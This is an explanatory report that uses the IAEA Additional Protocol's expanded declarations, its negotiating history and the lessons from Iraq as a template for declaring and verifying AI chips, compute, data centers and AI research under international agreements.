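# Expanded declarations under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a template for AI

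## Why nuclear declarations were widened after Iraq

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for years while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting its declared reactors. This prompted the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state declares its nuclear activities as a whole to the IAEA. The agency's Board of Governors approved the model text on 15 May 1997. Older agreements dealt mainly with uranium, thorium and plutonium. The Protocol adds research, buildings, the manufacture and export of equipment, and plans for the coming years, and it lets inspectors go to more places to check the state's declarations.

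An international agreement to monitor or limit advanced artificial intelligence would face much the same problem, because a government could accurately report some of its AI chips and omit the rest. The nuclear precedent is useful partly because its extensive negotiating record shows what states agreed to report and what they struck out.

### Accounts of declared material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires each member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state does so through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. All such agreements under the treaty follow a model that the IAEA's Board approved in April 1971, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The negotiators built the model around nuclear material because they regarded obtaining it as the main obstacle to making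 a bomb, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) explain in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, a history written for the US Department of Energy.

Under the agreement, the state runs a national system of accounts and reports to the IAEA how much nuclear material each facility holds, what has arrived and what has left. Inspectors measure or count the material at "strategic points" agreed in advance with the state, and compare the result with the state's accounts. They aim to detect in good time whether a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, has gone missing.

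A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. The agreements covered both, since their opening paragraphs refer to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors tested correctness and gave little attention to completeness. They checked entries in the state's accounts, such as the stated inventory of a store. If a building had no entry, they had no figure to check, and the routine rules gave them no right to enter it. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of such a building, but governments came to see that as confrontational. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one special inspection, at the request of Romania's own government.

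Full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so it largely left out mines and ore concentrate. A state could obtain exemptions for small quantities used in research. It did not have to report research or manufacturing that used no nuclear material, and its suppliers did not have to report the equipment they sold. Under the standard terms, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant to submit the design information. It could therefore lawfully build most of an enrichment plant before the IAEA heard of it. Rosenthal and colleagues regard some of these limits as necessary in 1970 to keep the system affordable, but harder to defend as enrichment technology grew cheaper and easier to get.

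### Iraq in 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited only the three facilities that Iraq had declared at its Al Tuwaitha nuclear research center: two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. After the war, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the agency far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did, and inspectors entered the rest of the site. They found that staff there had separated plutonium from uranium that Iraq had irradiated without reporting it, converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, and worked on neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction in a bomb.

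They had also built and run equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, bends along a tighter curve than uranium-238 and lands in a separate collector. Iraq had two production plants for this method elsewhere in the country, at Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. At Al Rashdiya, it was developing gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and it was building a centrifuge plant at Al Furat. A conversion plant at Al Jesira supplied the programme with processed uranium.

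How much of this did Iraq have a duty to report? The secret plutonium and enrichment work was a plain breach, and in August 1991 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, reported Iraq to the Board for non-compliance. But a large share of the programme lay in the gaps of the agreement, as the inventory that Rosenthal and colleagues draw up makes clear:

- Iraq correctly declared the ore concentrate that it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and left it alone. It produced more than 100 tons of its own at Al Qaim and fed that to Al Jesira. The agreement required no report on the Al Qaim output.
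- Workshops machined magnet poles and ion sources for the electromagnetic programme and made rotors for the centrifuges. Specialists would have recognised the purpose of such work at once, but no nuclear material was present, so Iraq owed no report.
- The plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat, and another large one at Al Atheer, were well advanced in construction. Iraq had no firm duty to mention them until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.
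- Foreign firms had supplied conversion equipment, high-voltage power supplies and centrifuge parts. Their governments had no obligation to tell the IAEA.

The accounts of declared material could be completely accurate and still reveal none of Iraq's secret nuclear research. At Tuwaitha, Iraq even used small quantities of material exempted from safeguards for this research.

Governments had perhaps assumed that national intelligence services would fill the gap. In the year before the war, several states were tracking and intercepting Iraqi purchases for the centrifuge programme, and at least one suspected Al Tarmiya. None of them gave the IAEA evidence it could act on. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that an earlier tip about Al Tarmiya would have changed much, because the IAEA would have needed a far stronger case to demand a special inspection. The first inspection team received a briefing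 on the site before it left Vienna in 1991, but the briefing named the wrong enrichment method.

Wider declarations help inspectors even though a government hiding a bomb programme will not declare it honestly. Once a state must report centrifuge workshops, failing to report one is itself a violation, and inspectors who find a trace of an unreported workshop can ask a specific question about it. Reports from exporters are even more useful, because they come from another state and the buyer cannot alter them.

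The IAEA also learned how to test whether a declaration was complete from its work in North Korea and South Africa. North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and its government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. IAEA samples suggested that there had been several campaigns, and American satellite images showed two disguised structures that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the IAEA Board referred the matter to the Security Council, which failed to compel compliance. South Africa let inspectors visit any location they asked to see. They investigated a test shaft under a concrete pad in the Kalahari Desert, and in 1993 the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA could reach a conclusion about completeness in South Africa because the government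 had chosen to cooperate, so the case does not show how well the same methods would work in a state that does not cooperate.

### Programme 93+2 and Committee 24

Blix asked for "sharper teeth" within months of the discoveries in Iraq, and the Board began with steps that needed no new treaty. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the IAEA's right to special inspections but said it expected them only on rare occasions. That year it also changed the rules so that states would supply design information much earlier. In 1993 it adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear equipment. The Secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, had first proposed that states also report imports and production, and that the IAEA have the right to verify the reports. After consultation, the reporting for equipment covered only exports, and the IAEA could only ask states to clear up inconsistencies.

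The larger effort, Programme 93+2, started in late 1993 with a two-year mandate. Its staff estimated the cost of the existing system, ran field trials of environmental sampling (wiping surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear work) and drafted an "expanded declaration". In March 1995 the Board endorsed the principle behind it, that safeguards should verify the correctness and completeness of what states declare.

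Whether the IAEA already had the powers to do so was a matter of legal interpretation. In the second volume of the same history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) describe two readings that the Secretariat put to the Board: a broad one, in which the duty to verify that nothing is missing implies whatever powers it requires, and a narrow one, in which each power must appear in the text. Spain leaned towards the broad reading and suggested that the Board or the General Conference could simply issue an interpretative declaration. Egypt argued for the narrow reading, and France, speaking for the European Union, wanted an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state. The Secretariat was cautious because safeguards agreements are bilateral, so the IAEA could not reinterpret them alone, and because a state could withdraw mere permission at any time.

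In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 covered measures the agency could take under its existing authority, including environmental sampling at places inspectors already visited, remote monitoring and the analysis of open sources. Part 2 covered measures that needed new authority. States would provide information about research without nuclear material, domestic manufacturers and uranium that had not yet reached the point where full accounting starts, and inspectors would have access to places outside declared facilities. The Board let Part 1 go ahead in June 1995, and Part 2 became the Additional Protocol.

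The Secretariat wrote three drafts between November 1995 and May 1996. The United States wanted the Board to adopt the measures without further delay, but in June 1996, after twelve hours of debate, the Board sent the third draft to Committee 24, a new negotiating body open to all IAEA members. The committee met from July 1996 to April 1997, and its chairman produced three more drafts. The Board approved the result on 15 May 1997 without changing it.

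States had raised much the same objections for years. Germany worried in 1993 that the IAEA would look like an "international police force", and developing countries feared that the cost would reduce the technical assistance they received. Brazil made the most practical objection, that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which would become liable to inspection even though most of their business might have nothing to do with nuclear energy. The Secretariat answered that it did not expect to ask for such access. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this assurance with the earlier one about special inspections. A power that everyone expects to go unused may be hard to use when it matters. Several governments added that their constitutions limited what they could demand of private firms and citizens. The committee responded by asking states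 to make "every reasonable effort" to obtain the information about some private activities.

Almost every delegation that spoke in June 1996 discussed which states the new measures should bind. Many states without nuclear weapons objected that they would take on new burdens while the five recognised nuclear powers and the countries outside the treaty took on none. China, India and Pakistan opposed extending the measures to states that had no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Protocol could not have passed unless the nuclear powers had offered to accept some of its measures themselves. They also cite the German researcher Oliver Meier, who says it took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change Germany's position.

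The proposed declarations narrowed during drafting. A February 1995 draft covered the nature of commercial, industrial and military undertakings near nuclear sites, as well as research at universities, but both references had been removed by May. Dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, stayed in the drafts longer. The United States wanted declarations to cover advanced laser research, high explosives and advanced materials, arguing that a clandestine programme could most easily grow around such technologies. The November 1995 draft included export licences for dual-use equipment. The May 1996 draft did not explicitly mention the category, though its list of items still contained beryllium, boron-10 and tritium. The final lists contain no dual-use items, and routine reports of equipment imports were also dropped.

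### Chips, compute and data centers

Dual-use goods are the closest nuclear counterpart to AI hardware. To train a large AI model, developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and AI accelerators are chips designed or mainly used to do it in parallel. Analysts commonly convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. "Compute" can mean computing power or the amount of calculation performed. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run, the sustained computation that produces a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

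The total follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × duration in seconds

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usually used in training. Ten thousand of them, running at 40 percent of peak for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand would take 45 days. A count of accelerators therefore sets a ceiling on what a state could train in a given period, but it does not show what, if anything, the state has trained, because the same chips also run finished models for users.

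Large runs need the chips close together, with fast connections between them, so companies install them in data centers. At the largest scale, they use campuses of several buildings that share power and cooling. In the example above, the chips alone draw about 7 megawatts.

Hardware is the usual candidate for declaration because it is easier to track than software. Anyone who holds a model's code and parameters can copy them easily, whereas inspectors can count accelerators. Few companies can make advanced accelerators, and a large installation needs a grid connection and cooling plant that are hard to hide. The negotiators of nuclear safeguards in 1970 reasoned similarly when they chose to monitor nuclear material, the ingredient that was hardest to get. This approach also risks repeating the mistake that Iraq exposed, because an exact inventory of registered chips would test whether a declaration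 was correct but not whether it was complete. An accelerator may also be used only for weather forecasts or film effects, whereas weapons-grade uranium has few innocent uses.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

No agreement in force in December 2026 requires a state to declare its accelerators, data centers or training runs to another state or an international body. The rules that affect chips across borders are mostly unilateral. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under American licences in November was the second-tier H200. That month the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese customers' use of chips in data centers abroad, where they can rent computing power. Renting complicates any declaration by territory, because a chip located in one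 state may be used by companies from another.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed with the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, the two governments agreed to restart talks.

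Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 talks in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but a White House fact sheet late on 25 September announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would notify to the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The published texts also used different terms, with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). This difference hardly matters for a hotline, but a declaration needs an agreed definition of everything in it.

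In the same week, 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint call for control of frontier AI, the most capable models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the signatories ask companies to test models before release and admit qualified outside assessors. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. Such a body could one day receive declarations, but the signatories do not ask states to report hardware, and the call is not binding. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed it. The United States and China, whose declarations would matter most, did not, nor did the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

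The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. Even if they did, an inventory of chips could not verify the promise, because the promise concerns who makes a decision, not how much computing power a state has. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

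## What an expanded declaration contains and how it is checked

An expanded declaration is the set of reports a state makes to the IAEA under Article 2 of the Additional Protocol. Each report covers one subject, such as research or exports. Together they describe the state's nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel, including work that involves no nuclear material. At the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), which reprints the legal text. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) expl
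ain how to prepare the reports. They are not binding, but nearly all states that had reported by 2004 followed them.

States also send the IAEA three other kinds of information, which overlap with the declaration. A material accounting report gives measured quantities, in grams for plutonium and kilograms for natural uranium. Its purpose is to calculate one figure for each area of a plant:

material unaccounted for = stock according to the books − stock physically present

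The expanded declaration has no such figure. For three of its items, the Protocol expressly does not require "detailed nuclear material accountancy", and for some exempted material an estimate is enough.

Facility design information describes how a plant works, so the IAEA can decide where to measure. The state supplies it in a separate questionnaire for each plant, and the declaration only refers to that questionnaire. A planned reactor is listed in the state's ten-year plan until the state has to supply design information on it.

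A state may volunteer information that the Protocol does not require. For example, the guidelines include a sample entry for a company that makes high-purity beryllium, which is not on the Protocol's lists. A state that leaves out such an entry breaks no rule, so inspectors can conclude nothing from its absence.

### The items and their AI counterparts

The table below pairs each item with its nearest equivalent in AI. "Close" means a state could list the AI equivalent in much the same way, as with a building or a shipment. "Loose" means something similar exists but negotiators would need a new definition or threshold. "First and yearly" means within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, then by 15 May each year.

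| Item | What the state reports | Deadline | Closest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material that the state funds, authorises or controls | First and yearly | State-backed research on training methods that needs few chips | Loose |
| 2.a.(ii) | Operating information agreed with the IAEA, such as crane movements at a plant | As agreed | Power or maintenance logs from a data center | Close |
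| 2.a.(iii) | Every building on each nuclear site, with a map | First and yearly | Every building on an AI data-center campus | Close |
| 2.a.(iv) | Scale of manufacturing listed in Annex I, such as centrifuge rotors | First and yearly | Output of plants that make accelerators and their memory | Close |
| 2.a.(v) | Uranium mines, and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | First and yearly; output of a single mine on request | None, since silicon is too common to track | Missing |
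| 2.a.(vi) | Uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for full accounting, above set tonnages | Stocks first and yearly; non-nuclear imports and exports yearly | Unfinished chips, and accelerators not yet in servers | Loose |
| 2.a.(vii) | Exempted material | First and yearly | Accelerators in small holdings or in non-AI use | Loose |
| 2.a.(viii) | Certain waste that safeguards no longer cover | 180 days before further processing; changes of location yearly | Retired accelerators that someone could put back to work | Loose |
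| 2.a.(ix) | Exports of items in Annex II; confirmation of imports | Exports quarterly, within 60 days; imports within 60 days of a request | Exports of accelerators and chipmaking machines | Close |
| 2.a.(x) | Approved plans for the next ten years | First and yearly | Approved plans for data centers and their power supply | Loose |
| 2.b.(i) | Private research on enrichment, on extracting plutonium from used fuel and on certain waste (best effort) | First and yearly | Companies' own research on training methods | Loose |
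| 2.b.(ii) | Activities outside a site that the IAEA thinks may serve it (best effort) | On request, "in a timely fashion" | Activities near a campus that may serve it | Close |
| 2.c | Clarification of any earlier entry | On request, with no fixed deadline | The same procedure | Close |

Article 2 also has no item that corresponds to a training run. It covers places, equipment, materials and projects, but not what an operator does with a machine from day to day. The nearest item is 2.a.(ii), which applies only if the state agrees.

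### The calendar

The IAEA illustrates the timing with an invented state, Ruritania, whose protocol enters into force on 30 April 2001. Its first report is a list of exports for May and June, due on 29 August, 60 days after the quarter ends. The main package, due by 27 October, contains nine declarations, one for each of seven subjects and one for each of Ruritania's two nuclear sites. The first annual updates are due on 15 May 2002.

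Every entry has a permanent number, such as 3-21 for entry 21 of declaration 3. In later years Ruritania sends only the entries that have changed, each with a reference to the old number. The IAEA assumes that any earlier entry not mentioned in an update is still valid. A state that doubles the size of a workshop without updating its entry has therefore made an incorrect declaration, not merely an outdated one. For the same reason, a state must report a cancelled research project one last time.

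The Protocol allows long delays in reporting. A state that changes a building on 1 January 2026 need not tell the IAEA until 15 May 2027, more than 16 months later. For an export on the same day, the limit is about five months. These delays do little harm when a reactor takes years to build, but a state could install 10,000 accelerators in January, finish the 90-day training run from the earlier example in April, and still report the installation on time 13 months later. An AI agreement would need quarterly reports or, for the largest runs, advance notice. The Protocol already requires a state to give the IAEA 180 days' notice before it starts separating elements from waste.

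### Building RA-18

A reader in Vienna can rarely tell that a single entry is false. It is much harder to keep several entries about the same place consistent for years, especially when they come from different ministries, companies and foreign exporters. Ruritania's building RA-18, a one-floor building of 1,070 square metres at the national nuclear research center, shows how this works. It appears in three declarations, and a fourth follows up the research done there:

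- **Research (entry 2-1).** The Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory, has begun a study of whether a laser method for separating isotopes could enrich uranium. It will examine two commercial laser systems and finish at the end of 2003.
- **Site (entry 3-21).** The building is an "enrichment development center" that includes centrifuge manufacturing. The Advanced Projects Agency leases about a third of it.
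- **Manufacturing (entry 5-1).** A company, Rotating Machines Inc., makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges there for a small enrichment plant on the same site. It can make about 200 a year and made 20 in the period.
- **Ten-year plan (entry 9-2).** If the study goes well, the laboratory will test the laser method on a small scale between 2003 and 2006.

Inspectors can test each link between these entries. The research entry covers only work without nuclear material. If inspectors found uranium particles in the laboratory's rooms, either the entry would be wrong or someone would have carried contamination over from the enrichment plant. The site and manufacturing entries must also be consistent with each other. A workshop with enough machine tools to make 2,000 rotors a year would contradict the stated capacity of 200, and a workshop that filled the whole building might too.

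The link between the workshop and the enrichment plant is probably the most valuable. Inspectors can count the centrifuges in the plant, add the spares and the broken ones, and compare the total with the workshop's output. If Rotating Machines made 20 and inspectors can find only 12, Ruritania has to explain where the other eight went. Inspectors can also use the plan to check timing. If a foreign supplier reported shipping enrichment lasers to the laboratory in early 2002, that would suggest the tests had started ahead of schedule.

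Ruritania's first update contains an apparent inconsistency, perhaps by accident. In May 2002 Ruritania reports that the Advanced Projects Agency now leases half of RA-18, but does not revise the entries for the study or the workshop. Under the rule on unrevised entries, an unchanged study now needs about 535 square metres instead of 357, and the workshop has kept its full capacity although it may have lost space. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an empty room, but an analyst who has never visited the building can ask about both points.

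Quantities can be compared in the same way. Ruritania lists 1,634 tonnes of uranium that is not yet under full accounting on 1 October 2001, and 1,629 tonnes on 31 December. Its mines produce 250 tonnes a year, or about 62 a quarter if output is steady. In those three months it imports about 12 tonnes for non-nuclear uses and exports about 28. The stock should therefore be:

1,634 + 62 + 12 − 28 = 1,680 tonnes

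About 51 tonnes no longer appear on the list. The material may have gone into fuel production or nuclear exports, which the IAEA can check against the accounting reports, or into finished ceramics and paint.

A similar calculation would work for accelerators, with chip factories in place of mines and retired chips in place of finished ceramics. Electricity would be another check. Suppose an exporter reports delivering 20,000 H100s to a campus whose declared buildings can supply 7 megawatts to chips, enough for about 10,000. About half the chips must then be idle, in storage or somewhere else.

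### From a question to a visit

IAEA analysts compare the declarations with one another, then with accounting reports, inspection results, procurement data, environmental samples and satellite images. When they find an inconsistency, they usually start with a written request for clarification under Article 2.c. The IAEA must give the state a chance to explain before asking for a visit, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose. Even then, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

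If doubts remain, inspectors can request complementary access, a visit to check for undeclared activity or to resolve a question about a declaration. Their rights depend on the place:

- On a nuclear site, or at a declared mine, store or waste location, they may choose places selectively, without a specific question.
- At a research laboratory or factory outside a site, they need a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it.
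- At any other location in the country, they also need a question or inconsistency, and at first they may only take environmental samples.

RA-18 stands on a nuclear site, so inspectors may choose to visit it. If Rotating Machines moved its workshop across town, inspectors would need a question about the state's declaration before they could visit. A state that cannot provide access outside its sites must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but the two could disagree about whether access is really impossible.

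The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of a visit, but two hours or less if inspectors already working on a site want to see another building there. Inspectors may look around, take samples and measure radiation, and at a factory they may examine production and shipping records. The state may send officials to accompany them, as long as this causes no delay. The IAEA must report what it did within 60 days, and the answer to any question within 30 days of establishing it.

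A state can ask for managed access to protect trade secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. In one of the guidelines' examples, the IAEA asks about a machine-tool factory 2.4 kilometres from Ruritania's research center, and Ruritania replies that some of the equipment would have to be covered during any visit. Such arrangements must not prevent inspectors from obtaining "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Managed access would suit a count of AI accelerators, since inspectors could count covered racks or check serial numbers without seeing a screen, but they would not learn which model the accelerators were training.

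Governments and companies would report less if their competitors could read what they reported. Article 15 therefore requires the IAEA to maintain strict confidentiality rules, including terms of employment for its staff and a procedure for handling breaches. The Board approves the rules and reviews them periodically.

Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Rosenthal and colleagues trace the phrase to irritation with the older inspections. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA must regularly reach a technical conclusion about every area of every plant that holds nuclear material, and many governments thought it did so by rote, without asking whether a particular check was worthwhile. They did not want the same routine in universities and private factories, many of which had never been subject to nuclear regulation.

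Japan proposed allowing visits only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Germany suggested a selective approach, such as random sampling. The final text combines the two, with selective visits where there is nuclear material and, elsewhere, visits prompted by a question. As a result, the IAEA never makes a visit to check most entries in an expanded declaration. It can accept this because the older agreement still provides systematic checks of nuclear material. AI has no such system, so an agreement that copied only the Protocol would rely on occasional visits to check even the basic count of accelerators.

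### AI proposals that use declarations

Some jurisdictions already require AI developers to report on their own systems. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such reports do not replace outside verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what outsiders would have to verify. It considers only large-scale use of compute, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months, and divides the verification task in two.

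Verification has two parts, which closely match the nuclear distinction between correctness and completeness. The first is to show that the declared uses comply with the rules. Inspectors must confirm that a model and its outputs came from the process the developer describes, and that the model has the required properties. A rule might, for example, require tests of how much a model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The second is to show that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for all the work done in known data centers and establishing that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips.

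Inspectors could check a known data center by comparing its capacity with the work its operator declares. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the declared work adds up to only 2 × 10^25, a third of the capacity is unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle. Idle chips draw less electricity, so a power meter that both sides trust could help show whether they were. However, a meter in a declared data center cannot detect an undeclared data center, and undeclared facilities were the problem in Iraq.

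Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance in this way, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. States could start using the three layers that rely on people with relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well these would work against loyal staff. Ruritania's declaration describes buildings, workshops and projects, whereas these proposals require declarations about models, data and code, which are closer to a nuclear plant's operating records.

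What a state must declare also depends on the rule the declaration supports. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the size of training runs. The essential entry in a declaration under that agreement would be the compute used in each run. A declaration supporting a rule on safety tests would need to identify the model and give the test results.

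*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. "We ran this test on this model before release" is such a claim, like "about 200 rotor tubes a year" in Ruritania's declaration, but "we develop AI responsibly" is too broad. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two sides could develop verification methods that both trust. According to the paper, some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and practical arrangements will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

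Which parts could begin now? Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, both for model development and for compute. The criteria are technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political willingness and the time required. Three tools illustrate the range:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
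|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and attempts to make their models misbehave | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data center | Low |

The ratings measure how easily someone could start, not how much the evidence would prove. An open-source database scores well because researchers can build it without permission from a government or company, but that also limits it to public information. Krawec attributes the strength of the IAEA's system to comparing states' reports, inspectors' findings and information from other sources. The database would supply only the last of these. The hardware list would supply a report to compare with the database, but it scores low because it requires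 a central body with the power to demand that report.

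## Declaring research that uses no controlled material

Even a complete list of hardware leaves out research, and nuclear research can advance far before it requires controlled material. Engineers can build a gas centrifuge, balance its rotor and run it at high speed without any uranium. They can also develop, without any plutonium, the pulsed columns and centrifugal contactors that mix and separate liquids in plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA gives these examples in its guidelines to explain Article 2.a.(i) of the Additional Protocol, which covers such research. Before the Protocol, a state could lawfully leave this work undeclared, as Iraq did with its rotor workshops.

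The item requires a state to give "a general description" and the location of fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, specifically authorises, controls or commissions it. This applies to research anywhere, so a state must also declare its part in a project abroad. Research that does involve nuclear material falls under the older safeguards agreement.

### Seven areas and their exclusions

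Article 18.a defines the research as activities "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven areas:

- conversion of nuclear material from one chemical form to another
- enrichment
- fabrication of nuclear fuel
- reactors
- critical facilities, which sustain a chain reaction at very low power for experiments
- reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium and uranium from used fuel
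- processing of intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, unless the work only repackages the waste or prepares it for storage without separating elements

The definition excludes theoretical and basic research. It also excludes work on industrial radioisotopes, on medical, hydrological and agricultural uses, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance. Otherwise the IAEA reads the definition broadly, to include improvements to existing processes, feasibility studies and computer simulations. If only part of a large project uses uranium, the state declares the rest under this item.

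Rosenthal and colleagues record that Egypt and Slovakia proposed dropping the Protocol's item on research without nuclear material. The first draft covered all such research "to the extent known" to the state. Germany objected in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for this work, mostly without registering it with the government. After the October 1996 meetings, the committee's chairman moved research without state involvement to a separate item, which requires states only to make every reasonable effort to declare it. He agreed with the United Kingdom that any link to the state would bring research under the firm duty to declare.

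The IAEA counts ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing as links between a government and research. Licensing could matter most for AI, because private companies do most of the leading research. A government that licensed such research would probably have to declare it, while a government that left it unregulated would only have to make its best efforts to do so.

### The two-question test

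States found the phrase "theoretical or basic scientific research" hard to apply, so the 2004 guidelines reduce it to two questions:

1. If the research succeeds, will it have a direct application?
2. Is that application, wholly or partly, the development of one of the listed nuclear processes?

A state declares the research only if both answers are yes. Both are yes for a chemist who measures reaction rates to help develop a reprocessing method, although the measurements might look like ordinary chemistry. A colleague who does similar chemistry to recover a medical isotope from an irradiated target also has a direct application, but medicine is not a listed process, so the state need not report that work. The test depends on the researchers' current purpose. Research meant to add to knowledge is basic, even though it may turn out to be useful later.

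Safety research shows how the second question works. A state must declare research on preventing an accidental chain reaction, removing heat after a loss of coolant, or controlling a reactor. The IAEA reasons that nobody can develop a reactor without solving these problems, so the work is part of reactor development even if its motive is to protect people. The state may leave out studies of how low doses of radiation affect health over many years, or of how radioactive substances move through the environment, because they do not help anyone build a reactor. A device that checks the pipes of a reactor's cooling system is also exempt because it counts as maintenance, even though a broken pipe would be a safety problem. The guidelines acknowledge that some cases will need judgment and recommend asking the IAEA.

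### What a project entry contains

An entry gives the project's title and number, the area of the fuel cycle, the state's connection to the work, a brief description, the objectives and how far the researchers have met them. It also gives the intended application, if that is not obvious, and any foreign partner. The address has to be exact enough for inspectors to find the place and compare it with other declared locations. Work at several locations needs a separate entry for each. The state may also point out rooms where it would want managed access.

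The guidelines do not require drawings, test data, budgets or researchers' names. One of Ruritania's entries describes a university project to design an oven for baking nuclear fuel pellets. It states that the oven must meet specified temperature requirements, without giving the temperatures, and that the team will build a prototype after finishing the design. The entry shows an inspector what kind of machine to expect and when, but reveals very little to a competitor.

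### A candidate definition for AI

AI research can also advance a long way on very little of the resource that inspectors would count. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. One is the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies most current language models. The experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a single H100 would need:

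4 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The 90-day training run in the earlier example uses about 750,000 times as much compute. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no calculation, because they only made the same mathematics run faster. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. But researchers with fewer chips could probably have used them more carefully.

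Modelled on Article 18.a, an AI definition might cover research specifically related to developing or improving:

- algorithms for training general-purpose models
- model architectures, meaning the arrangement of calculations inside a model
- methods of producing or selecting training data
- methods of running finished models that raise their capability or reduce the compute they need
- methods of training one model across separate sites
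- the design and manufacture of AI accelerators
- AI systems that carry out research in any of these areas

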